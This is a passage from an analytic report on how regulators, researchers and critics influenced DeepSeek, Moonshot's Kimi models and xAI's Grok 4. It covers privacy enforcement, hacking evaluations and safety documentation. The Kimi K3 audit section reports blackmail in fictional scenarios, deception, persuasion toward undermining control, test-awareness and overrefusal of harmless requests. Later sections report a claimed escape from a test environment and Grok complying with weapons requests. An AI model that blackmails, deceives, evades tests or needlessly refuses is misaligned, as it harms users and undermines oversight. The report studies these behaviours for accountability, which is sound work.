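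*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes an unprecedented wave of regulatory scrutiny after the release of R1. Much of it required no answer from DeepSeek. Australia banned the company's products from government devices in February 2025, and the Czech government told its public administration in July to stop using them (Insurance Journal, *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek*, 2026). The Italian and South Korean cases are more informative about the company because regulators there questioned it and recorded what it did next.

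### Italy's privacy questions

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data on servers in China. The Garante also asked what information the company used to train its models, according to its press release, *IA* (2025). DeepSeek had 20 days to reply, according to QuotidianoPiù (2025). Also on 28 January, Euroconsumers (2025), a group of consumer organisations, asked the Garante for an urgent temporary restriction on DeepSeek's use of Italians' data.

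DeepSeek replied on 29 January. According to the Garante's resulting order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the company said that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was gone but that the website still worked for people who had already registered. It rejected DeepSeek's argument because the GDPR also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. On 30 January it ordered the company to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and opened a fuller investigation.

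The order lists several breaches. DeepSeek's privacy policy was incomplete, was available only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data, and the company had no representative in the EU. The Garante also found that storing data in China breached the GDPR's security requirements and that DeepSeek's reply breached its duty to cooperate. It reached these conclusions within two days, mostly by reading the privacy policy. This was enough to establish that the policy was in the wrong language and that the company had named no representative, but it provided little evidence about how securely DeepSeek stored data.

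DeepSeek in effect refused, and gave a reason. Its only change was to withdraw the app, which fixed none of the faults the Garante found, and it used the withdrawal to argue that the law did not apply to it.

The order does not seem to have ended the service in Italy either. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months later, officials from a different Italian regulator typed questions into DeepSeek in Italian and recorded its replies. The Garante had warned of fines and criminal penalties for disobeying the order, but these are hard to impose on a company with no office in the EU. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) tried to get round this problem in June 2025 by reporting the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Apple and Google, which have much more to lose in Europe than DeepSeek does, then had to decide whether to block the app in Germany.

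### South Korea's inspection of the app

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) wrote to DeepSeek's headquarters with similar questions on 31 January, three days after the Garante. It asked who was responsible for personal data, what the company collected and why, and whether it shared the data with anyone, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*. The commission also began its own analysis of the service, so it did not depend entirely on DeepSeek for information.

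This time DeepSeek engaged and, according to The Express Tribune, acknowledged that it had overlooked some Korean data protection requirements. New downloads of the app stopped on 15 February. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the withdrawal as voluntary and reports that it came after investigators detected the app silently contacting servers belonging to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. DeepSeek's website stayed open throughout, as ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) noted at the time, so the suspension slowed DeepSeek's growth in the country without cutting off Korean users.

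The PIPC announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies, three in China and one in the US, without telling the users or asking for their consent. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) puts the number of users at 1.5 million. The data included the full text of users' prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance.

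Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek argued in its defence that Volcano was legally separate from ByteDance and that DeepSeek needed the transfers to improve security and the app's interface. The PIPC answered that neither purpose required users' entire prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

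By then DeepSeek had made other changes. On 17 March it began letting users keep their conversations out of its training data, an option rival chatbots already offered. On 28 March it submitted a revised privacy policy. It also fixed several security weaknesses that foreign media had criticised and introduced age checks. It had previously claimed not to collect data from children under 14, but had not checked users' ages.

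One of the changes shows that a company's documents can mislead. DeepSeek's privacy policy had stated that it collected the patterns and rhythms of users' typing, which alarmed many readers. The company told the PIPC that it had never done so anywhere, and had written the clause prematurely while still designing the service. It then deleted the clause. The denial rests on DeepSeek's word. If it is true, an outsider who had only the policy would have been wrong about the typing data as well as the transfers to Volcano, which the policy left out.

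The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and publish its privacy policy in Korean. Such a recommendation is not binding unless the company accepts it within ten days, in which case it has the same force as a correction order and the company must report its progress within 60 days. The commission let DeepSeek decide when to bring the app back. On 28 April, 72 days after the suspension began, DeepSeek published a Korean policy and downloads resumed, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, which says the company partly accepted the recommendations. Digital Policy Alert, a database of government actions on technology, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

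There is strong evidence that the PIPC influenced DeepSeek. All the changes with known dates came after the PIPC's first letter, though some came before it published its findings. Other privacy regulators were also pressing DeepSeek that spring and may have contributed to the opt-out and the new privacy policy. They are less likely to have caused the end of the transfers to Volcano, which the PIPC had specifically challenged. Outsiders can partly check that the transfers have ended by watching where the app sends data, but this does not show whether Volcano has deleted old prompts from its servers in Beijing.

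There are several possible reasons why DeepSeek denied that Italian regulators had authority over it but then cooperated with Korean ones. In Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws*, the head of the PIPC reported that the company considered South Korea an important market. The Koreans also offered it a way to return to the market, whereas the Garante imposed an open-ended ban within two days of its first question. Conceding that the GDPR applied would have exposed DeepSeek to regulators across the EU, a much larger concession than accepting one country's law. The company may also have been overwhelmed in the last week of January, when its app had suddenly become famous, and taken better advice afterwards. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

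### Italy's consumer case

DeepSeek later cooperated with an Italian regulator too. The AGCM, which enforces Italy's competition and consumer law, opened a case on 2 April 2025 over hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements in a model's answers. It complained that DeepSeek did not warn users about them clearly enough. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a decision by Italy's communications regulator, quotes the charge at length. The only notice in the chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only", in English even when the user wrote in Italian. DeepSeek's terms of use did admit that answers might contain errors, but users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage to find the terms, which were also in English.

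DeepSeek did not reply when the AGCM tried to send it the notice in April, so the AGCM published the notice in its bulletin on 16 June, according to DeepSeek's *PS12942* (2025), a later filing by its lawyers. It is unclear whether DeepSeek ignored the April notice or never saw it. In late August the company asked to see the case file, and in September it attended a hearing, answered the AGCM's questions and offered commitments.

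It did not concede the point. According to AGCM (2025), the decision that closed the case, DeepSeek argued that no AI developer had found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that its existing notices were adequate. But it promised to do the following:

- display a permanent notice in Italian under the chat box, telling users always to check answers because they may contain inaccuracies, and a similar notice on the registration page;
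- add a further warning to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance;
- translate its terms of use into Italian and show that version to anyone with an Italian internet address;
- train its staff in Italian consumer law and reduce the number of hallucinations its models produce.

The AGCM accepted these commitments on 16 December 2025 and made them binding, without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. The company had 90 days to carry them out. If it failed, the AGCM could fine it between €10,000 and €10 million. For repeated failures, the AGCM could also suspend its business for up to 30 days.

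The new notices match the complaint almost point by point, and DeepSeek offered them expressly to settle it. No other cause seems likely, since the AGCM believed that DeepSeek had never before adapted its site to a particular country. The AGCM's announcement, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (April 2026), reported that permanent warnings in Italian were in place. It also covered similar settlements with the French developer Mistral and with NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots. DeepSeek's early silence therefore does not seem to have led to unusually harsh terms.

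The promise to reduce hallucinations is much weaker. DeepSeek described three stages: filtering unreliable material out of the training data, training the model further with specially written questions and answers and a system that penalises invented statements, and letting the model search the internet for current facts. The filing sets no target and gives no starting rate from which to measure improvement. It also describes several of the measures as already taken, including the search button. The AGCM praised the commitment as an experiment in getting AI models to correct themselves, but it would be difficult to show that DeepSeek had broken it.

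The settlement is also hard to reconcile with the Garante's order. In January DeepSeek had told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy, but by the autumn it was promising the AGCM that it would tailor its website to Italian users. The AGCM's decision does not mention that the Garante had forbidden DeepSeek to process those users' data. AGCOM also disagreed with the AGCM, arguing that DeepSeek worked like a search engine and so came under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCOM enforces. It reserved the right to act itself. When several regulators have separate powers over a company, the company can settle with the one that demands the least.

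### The database that Wiz found

Wiz, a cloud security company, had no legal power over DeepSeek. In January 2025 its researchers examined the parts of DeepSeek's systems that anyone could reach from the internet, and within minutes they found a database that required no password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and the secret keys that one piece of software uses to access another. Anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it. Wiz reported that its researchers looked only far enough to establish what the database contained.

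The researchers told *Wired* that they reported the open database to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess. Nobody replied, but about half an hour later the database was no longer open to the public. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told Reuters that closing it off took less than an hour. Wiz published its account on 29 January, the same day that DeepSeek told the Garante that European law did not apply to it.

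DeepSeek did not reply to Wiz or publicly credit it, but it fixed exactly the problem Wiz had reported, and so soon after the warning that it had very likely read Wiz's messages. Luttwak pointed out that the database was so easy to find that others had probably found it too. Closing it could not recover anything they had copied, and the repair does not mean that DeepSeek's other systems were secure.

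### Peer review of the R1 paper

After posting a paper about R1 online in January 2025, DeepSeek chose to submit it to *Nature*, which published a revised version on 17 September with the reviewers' reports and the company's replies. R1 was thought to be the first major large language model to go through peer review. Eight specialists reviewed the paper, and DeepSeek had to satisfy them and the editors to get it published.

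According to *Nature*'s editorial on the paper, the reviewers said it contained too little information about safety testing. For example, DeepSeek had not estimated how easily someone could build an unsafe model from R1-Zero, an earlier version trained to reason by trial and error without first seeing worked examples. DeepSeek responded by adding a section on how it had evaluated R1's safety and how the model compared with its rivals. The tests used public and in-house question sets and covered several languages and jailbreaks.

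DeepSeek was fairly candid about R1's safety. It rated the model as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce dangerous material such as plans for making explosives, that the model's stronger reasoning could make such plans more workable, and that further training could remove its protections. DeepSeek gave a higher rating to R1 combined with its "risk control system", a separate filter that checks conversations. That rating is of limited use to people who run the downloaded model, because they have to set up a similar filter themselves to get the same kind of protection.

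DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and peer reviewers do not usually rerun a company's experiments. Thirteen days later, CAISI reported that a newer version of R1 had complied with almost every malicious request under a common jailbreak. Both accounts can be true, because GPT-4o was already more than a year old and CAISI compared DeepSeek with stronger American models. But a reader who saw only the word "moderate" might not realize how easily the safeguards could be bypassed.

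The reviewers also got answers that outsiders could not have obtained from the weights. One asked whether R1's training data might have included the test questions. DeepSeek explained how it had tried to remove such material and added results on tests that appeared only after the model's release. It also stated that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, although the training data could have included web text written by other AI systems. Readers still have to trust the company on this, but the statement is public and specific enough for later evidence to contradict it.

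DeepSeek changed what it disclosed about R1 in response to peer reviewers' requests. The review did not make the model safer, and FAR.AI's results for V4 Pro give little evidence that it led DeepSeek to strengthen later models.

### Stakes and costs

The table applies the six questions about influence to each case.

| Case | Did practice change? | After DeepSeek learned of the concern? | Does the change match it? | Did DeepSeek give it as the reason? | Other explanations | Did it last? |
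|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, privacy | It withdrew the app but kept the website | Yes, within about a day | Poorly | No, it denied that the law applied | A wish to stay outside EU law | The website still answered in Italian in December 2025 |
| South Korea | Yes, in several ways | Yes | Closely | Largely, in its dealings with the PIPC | Pressure from other privacy regulators | Probably; the case closed in November 2025 |
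| Italy, consumer notices | Yes | Yes | Almost point by point | Yes, in binding commitments | Few | In place by April 2026, according to the AGCM |
| Wiz | Yes, it closed the database | Yes, within an hour | Exactly | No | Few | No sign of a reversal |
| *Nature* | Yes, it disclosed more | Yes | Closely | Yes, in its replies to reviewers | Few | The disclosure covers R1 only |

DeepSeek was most responsive when a change was easy and brought it something in return. The Italian notices required a translation and a few lines of text, and they removed the risk of a fine. Closing the database took almost no effort, and leaving it open after a warning would have made the bad publicity much worse. *Nature* asked for more work and some unflattering results, but offered the prestige of publication. DeepSeek gave up the most in South Korea, where it went ten weeks without new downloads, lost training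 data from users who opted out and stopped using a supplier in the way it had planned. In exchange, it regained full access to a market it wanted. DeepSeek gave almost nothing to the Garante, which asked for at least as much as South Korea and offered less.

Most of these changes have little to do with whether DeepSeek's models are dangerous. The Korean changes concern privacy, apart from some security repairs to the service, and the Italian ones mainly concern what the company tells consumers. Wiz got DeepSeek to secure a server. The promise to reduce hallucinations is about accuracy and would not make a model harder to jailbreak or hijack. The focus of these changes partly reflects the limits of privacy and consumer law. *Nature*'s reviewers asked about dangerous misuse, but anyone could already download R1 by the time they saw the paper.

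## The British and US governments' tests of Moonshot's Kimi models

DeepSeek changed its practice mainly for outsiders who could offer it something or penalise it. The government institutes that tested the Kimi models had nothing to offer their developer, the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and could not penalise it.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said the weights would follow by 27 July. On 23 July, while the weights were still unpublished, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only hacking. They concluded that K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model most capable of hacking. They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

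### Access to K3 before its weights were public

The institutes do not explain how they got access, beyond citing "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" as the reason they ran only a selection of their tests. In a separate post on open-weight models, UK AISI wrote that it planned to test K3 the same way as other open models once Moonshot released the weights, which suggests that it did not yet have them. The testers therefore probably used a hosted copy, either through the public interface or by arrangement with Moonshot. There is no record that they asked the company for help or that it gave any, so K3 should not count as a case of refusal.

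The institutes called their assessment preliminary because their testing was limited. They based K3's overall hacking score on one benchmark, while the other models' scores drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. K3's score therefore has a wider margin of error. The capability scale is similar to the one CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI usually tests open models more broadly, using both narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and attacks on simulated networks.

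### Two tests of hacking ability

The single benchmark was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The tester tells the model about a vulnerability, and the model tries to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. The benchmark records how far the model gets. An early milestone is crashing the program, a later one is reading and changing its memory at will, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

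The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 sequential steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave each model initial access to the network and up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

The table combines the institutes' figures with the more exact ExploitBench scores from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) and GLM-5.2's full-exploit result from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

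| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed in 10 attempts | 1 | not given | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3's score of 32.2% comes entirely from partial progress, because it never reached the last milestone, so the score doesn't mean that K3 could break into a third of the targets. Partial progress is still useful to a skilled attacker, who might finish the work by hand. K3 may also be able to write a full exploit even though it failed on all 41 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample of similar vulnerabilities, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

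The average of 17 steps is also easy to misread, because it doesn't show that one attempt succeeded completely. The other nine must have ended around step 15 on average. An attacker can keep trying and needs only one attempt to work. If K3's true success rate were 10% and each attempt were independent, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to over 40%.

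The institutes judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They warned that the simulation was easier than a real attack in several respects. Nobody was defending the network, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a route through it.

### Ability and safeguards

These results measure what K3 can do. Its low scores don't show whether its safeguards work, because a model may be poor at hacking and still help anyone who asks.

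The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models so that refusals would not lower their scores. There is no sign that Moonshot gave them an equivalent version of K3, but K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the comparison of ability is probably fair. It is less useful for comparing the products available to the public, because people get the American models with safeguards on and may get much less help than a score of 76.2% implies, while K3 attempted the attacks as it was.

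UK AISI and CAISI did not measure K3's safeguards in any detail, and they report no refusal rate or jailbreaking tests. CAISI's evaluation of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, does not report them either. CAISI tested that model in November 2025, the month of its release, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. K2 Thinking matched V3.1 on Cybench, a hacking test, and scored 50.5% on another, CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7% for V3.1 and 65.6% for GPT-5. It narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

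CAISI also found that censorship in K2 Thinking depended heavily on language, so testing only in English would have missed most of it. When the questions were in Chinese, the model's answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, about as many as DeepSeek's R1-0528. The figure was only 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

### An independent audit of K3's behaviour

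*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) is the most detailed outside study of K3's safeguards. Agarwal published it himself in August, without peer review. He tested the model through Moonshot's own service, with the model's written reasoning switched on and the company's filter active. He also tested the released weights on servers run by another company, Together, with reasoning off and without such a filter. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even in a compressed format its files take up about 1.4 terabytes, and few outsiders could run it on their own machines.

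| Test | Moonshot's service | Released weights at Together |
|---|---|---|
| Resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score when given a reason to deceive (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempted persuasion on topics about undermining control | 7% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused or left unanswered | 70% | 4% |
| Harmful requests refused or left unanswered | 98% | 86.5% |

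K3 looks much safer on Moonshot's service in every row except the one on harmless requests. Agarwal attributes the high refusal figures in that row to the filter, which returned empty replies to most of the harmless questions. An empty reply cannot contain a lie or a threat, so the filter may also have improved some of the other scores. But Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning setting at the same time, so he cannot tell how much each contributed. The right-hand column is the better guide for a business that downloads the weights and runs them without a filter and with reasoning off.

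It is odd that a filter strict enough to block harmless questions did not stop K3 from attempting cyberattacks for the institutes in July. Moonshot may have tightened the filter after those tests, the filter may focus on subjects other than hacking, or the institutes may have accessed K3 in a way that did not go through the filter.

K3 also often recognised that it was being tested. It said so in 91% of the blackmail runs on the released weights and in 98% of runs of a scenario involving murder. In a sample of 100 transcripts that Agarwal read himself, 53 named Anthropic, whose researchers published the original scenarios, so the scenarios may have been in K3's training data. K3 never chose murder, but good behaviour in a test that a model recognises is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

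Agarwal's jailbreaking result needs similar caution, because a model can score well on fixed prompts and still fail against a determined attacker. On StrongREJECT, which uses fixed prompts and scores models from 0 (most resistant) to 1, K3 scored 0.048, close to GPT-4o's 0.053. DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than both, at 0.032, even though its safeguards had almost always failed in FAR.AI's tests.

The audit also has problems. In the main text, 22–26% is the range of blackmail rates on the released weights under two scoring methods, but in an appendix the same range is the spread between the two set-ups. Agarwal says all his logs are public but acknowledges that K3's item-by-item answers on two knowledge tests are missing. His evidence that the set-up matters is fairly strong because the differences are so large, but the exact percentages deserve less trust until someone else reproduces them.

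### Moonshot's response and its next model

Agarwal asked Moonshot for a reply on 6 August and had received none when he published four days later, though that gave the company little time. The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm with a commercial interest in concern about AI hacking, claimed in August that K3 had escaped a UK AISI test environment, and that Moonshot did not immediately comment. The company also did not respond when Reuters reviewed research on deception by Chinese AI agents, including a simulated business tender in which agents running on models from Moonshot and other companies made false claims about their abilities. The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, which carries the Reuters review, notes that Moonshot has said it regularly tests its systems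 and updates its safeguards.

In October, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material about hacking from the training data and from the environments in which the model practises tasks, while keeping general coding skills. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. No outsider has verified the figures. Publishing them was unusual for a Chinese developer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found safety results for only 3.6% of the models it reviewed from nine such companies, as The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports.

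Removing the training material makes sense for an open-weight model because users can easily undo refusal training, while teaching a model a skill it never properly learned probably takes more data and expertise. The measured effect was modest, though. K3.1 Pro failed twice as often as the unrestricted version but still succeeded about four times in five, and by Moonshot's own account it outperformed its predecessor at hacking.

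Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed American models, the July results imply that Moonshot could make its open models far better at hacking and still meet that aim.

The evidence that the July assessment caused the change is weak. The timing fits, and both concern hacking, but Moonshot does not appear to have cited the assessment. The institutes had described K3 as less capable than its American rivals, which gave Moonshot little reason to make its successor weaker. Other pressures were at least as strong. American developers had disclosed over the summer that their models had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations, and a week before Moonshot's announcement China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools.

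### Buyers and legislators

American companies that use Chinese models do not seem to have relied much on government tests when choosing them. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month joint investigation into American companies' use of these models. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and reviewed internal evaluation records, so the companies had done some testing of their own. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), all three said they chose models for performance, cost, response speed and flexibility. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through a paid interface.

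Anysphere, which had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, citing "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Yong, Mahajan and colleagues had published an independent safety evaluation of K2.5 earlier in 2026, which Agarwal cites, but there is no sign that it influenced Anysphere. The company may also have had a commercial motive. SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops the Grok models, and Anysphere has helped to train them.

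Legislators made more use of evaluations. In their foreword, the committees' two Republican chairmen cite NIST's judgement that a model from Zhipu, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, was the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. They also cite a September report by an American developer, unnamed in the foreword, that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits on its own. The American developer competes with Zhipu, so its claim needs independent confirmation. If the claim is right, the July assessment's reassuring finding that neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full exploit was out of date for the best Chinese open models within about two months.

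The committees' main recommendations do not depend on test results. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want to ban all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Such a ban would give Moonshot no incentive to improve its safeguards, because even a model that passed every test would be banned. The committees also recommended shared evaluation infrastructure, but as part of an effort to build American open-weight models.

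The committees found that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren calls the discussion of these risks "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system may have hidden security problems, wherever it comes from. A backdoor is one example. In their foreword, the chairmen raise a more specific concern, that anyone can adapt an open-weight model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. A company that buys the product may never learn that CAISI or anyone else has tested the underlying model, and the adaptation may have changed how the model behaves.

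DoorDash described precautions that do not depend on an evaluation finding every fault. It treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and uses several overlapping guardrails. It also checks model files against cryptographic hashes, which show whether a file has been altered since it was published. A hash cannot reveal a fault that the developer put in the file before publication, so DoorDash would have to rely on its other precautions to limit the damage.

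## The missing safety documents for xAI's Grok 4

Outsiders could download DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, but not Grok 4. xAI released it on 9 July 2025 through a paid subscription and an API, without a system card. After weeks of criticism, the company published one in August, along with a safety framework. It is hard to tell how much the criticism influenced xAI, because it had already promised a framework and new EU rules were taking effect at about the same time.

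### xAI's promises before Grok 4

In May 2024 xAI was one of 16 organisations that agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks. According to Nolan's Fortune article, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025), they also promised to disclose what their models could do and how they had assessed the risks. xAI had not publicly joined the 2023 White House commitments, under which companies agreed to publish reports on their major new models. It had therefore never promised a system card by name, though its Seoul commitments covered much of what one contains.

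The signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. xAI released an eight-page draft that month and said it planned an updated version within three months. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors AI companies, quotes this plan from the draft. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out that the 10 May deadline had passed without an update. Çelebi and the TechCrunch report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* both wrongly place the Seoul summit in February 2025, but the missed deadline is not in doubt.

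xAI was late, but some signatories did worse. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. xAI was among them, while IBM, Mistral and Samsung, which had signed at Seoul, were not.

### The antisemitic posts and the launch

On 8 July 2025, the day before Grok 4 launched, an earlier version of Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please" and that xAI would fix the problem. He and his team did not mention the episode during the hour-long launch, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI later apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior".

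The company blamed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, since before the criticism of Grok 4, but what it published was incomplete. In *Grok 4*, a post on his software blog, Willison first traced the problem to a line about politically incorrect claims in the published prompts. On 12 July he added that xAI had blamed different instructions, which it had never put on GitHub, so relying on the published prompts had led him to the wrong conclusion. He also quotes a reader who objects that changing the prompt does not make other companies' models racist, which suggests that weak safety training contributed.

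Willison and other users noticed a related fault in Grok 4, which sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. Within days, xAI acknowledged the fault, explained that the model was trying to align its opinions with the company's, changed the prompts and posted the new ones on GitHub. The fix closely matched what users had complained about, although xAI said it had spotted the behaviour itself.

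### Criticism from rivals' employees

The best-known critics of xAI's decision to release Grok 4 without a system card worked for its competitors. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible". He complained that there was no system card and no information about tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make weapons. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless" and said it broke with the practice of other major developers.

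Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* quotes Barak, who wrote that he had not wanted to comment because he worked for a competitor, "but it's not about competition". Nobody can verify Barak's motive, but it matters little to his main claim, because anyone could check whether a system card existed. Willison, who did not work for a rival, had noticed its absence the morning after the launch.

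A competitor's interest matters more when he chooses whom to criticise and how strongly. OpenAI and Google had both released models that year before publishing their cards. Marks acknowledged that both had "issues", but argued that they at least tested their models before release and documented the findings, while xAI did not. He could know that xAI had published no findings, but not whether it had done any testing.

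Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was false to say the company had run no dangerous-capability tests, but he gave no results. His statement has the same weakness as the critics' inferences, since he also had a tie to one side and outsiders could not check what he said. It also answered only part of the complaint, because tests of a model's abilities don't show whether its safeguards work.

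Fortune asked xAI whether a system card existed and whether the company would release one. xAI did not respond.

### An anonymous test of Grok 4

The most alarming evidence came from one anonymous first-time poster on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. In *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), the poster reported that on 10 and 11 July the model had given detailed help with chemical weapons, illegal drugs, extremist propaganda and self-harm. Simple requests were enough, without a sophisticated jailbreak. In several cases, Grok complied even though the visible summary of its reasoning described the request as dangerous or illegal.

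These few answers show that the safeguards failed on those requests, but they don't support the sweeping claim in the post's title. The tester did not say how many requests Grok refused and did not try the same requests on other companies' models. The post reasonably left out most of the dangerous detail, so readers could not judge whether the instructions would have worked. The tester also did not examine malicious code, child safety or advanced biological weapons. Nobody appears to have repeated the test systematically.

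Some other evidence supports the same conclusion. Barak said that Grok offered advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, though he may have been relying on the same post. AI Lab Watch reported that in late August Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for instructions on making a chemical weapon, but stopped doing so shortly afterwards. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, the page offering the model to its cloud customers, is the most useful corroboration, because a company has little reason to disparage a product it is selling. It reports that Microsoft's own tests found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other directly sold models they covered, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, though it gives no figures.

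xAI seems to have reacted quickly. By 15 July the tester noticed new filters that blocked some chemical, biological and self-harm queries by keyword, but these did not stop any of the methods in the post. The next day the tester reported a brief conversation with a member of xAI's safety staff. xAI was therefore talking to an anonymous critic in the same week that it ignored a magazine. The filters covered some of the subjects in the post, so it may have prompted them, but xAI did not say so and other people were complaining about Grok too.

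Some readers on LessWrong thought that the test had little bearing on the most serious dangers. One argued that the risk of an AI system disempowering humanity depends on how capable it is, not on whether it says ugly things, and that a company is not negligent for ignoring "safety theater". After xAI had published its first card, another replied that the company was now relying on safeguards to prevent biological and chemical misuse, so if they did not work, it had failed at something basic that it was trying to do. The reply seems right about xAI's competence, but it does not refute the first reader's point that refusals are weak evidence of whether a far more capable model would be controllable.

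### The first model card

On 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch, xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and its finished framework. The card included the kind of results that Hendrycks had left out. It did not date the tests, so it does not show whether xAI ran them before the 9 July launch.

Marks had wondered whether the unpublished tests would show a need for extra safeguards, and by xAI's own account they did. The API version of Grok 4 answered 60% of questions correctly on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 22% for human experts. On a test of finding mistakes in biological laboratory protocols, it scored 47%, compared with 38% for experts. xAI wrote that it had added filters for biological and chemical weapons because of these abilities. Good scores on such tests do not mean a model can guide a novice to a working weapon. Still, customers had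 been using Grok 4 for six weeks before xAI told them that it considered the filters necessary.

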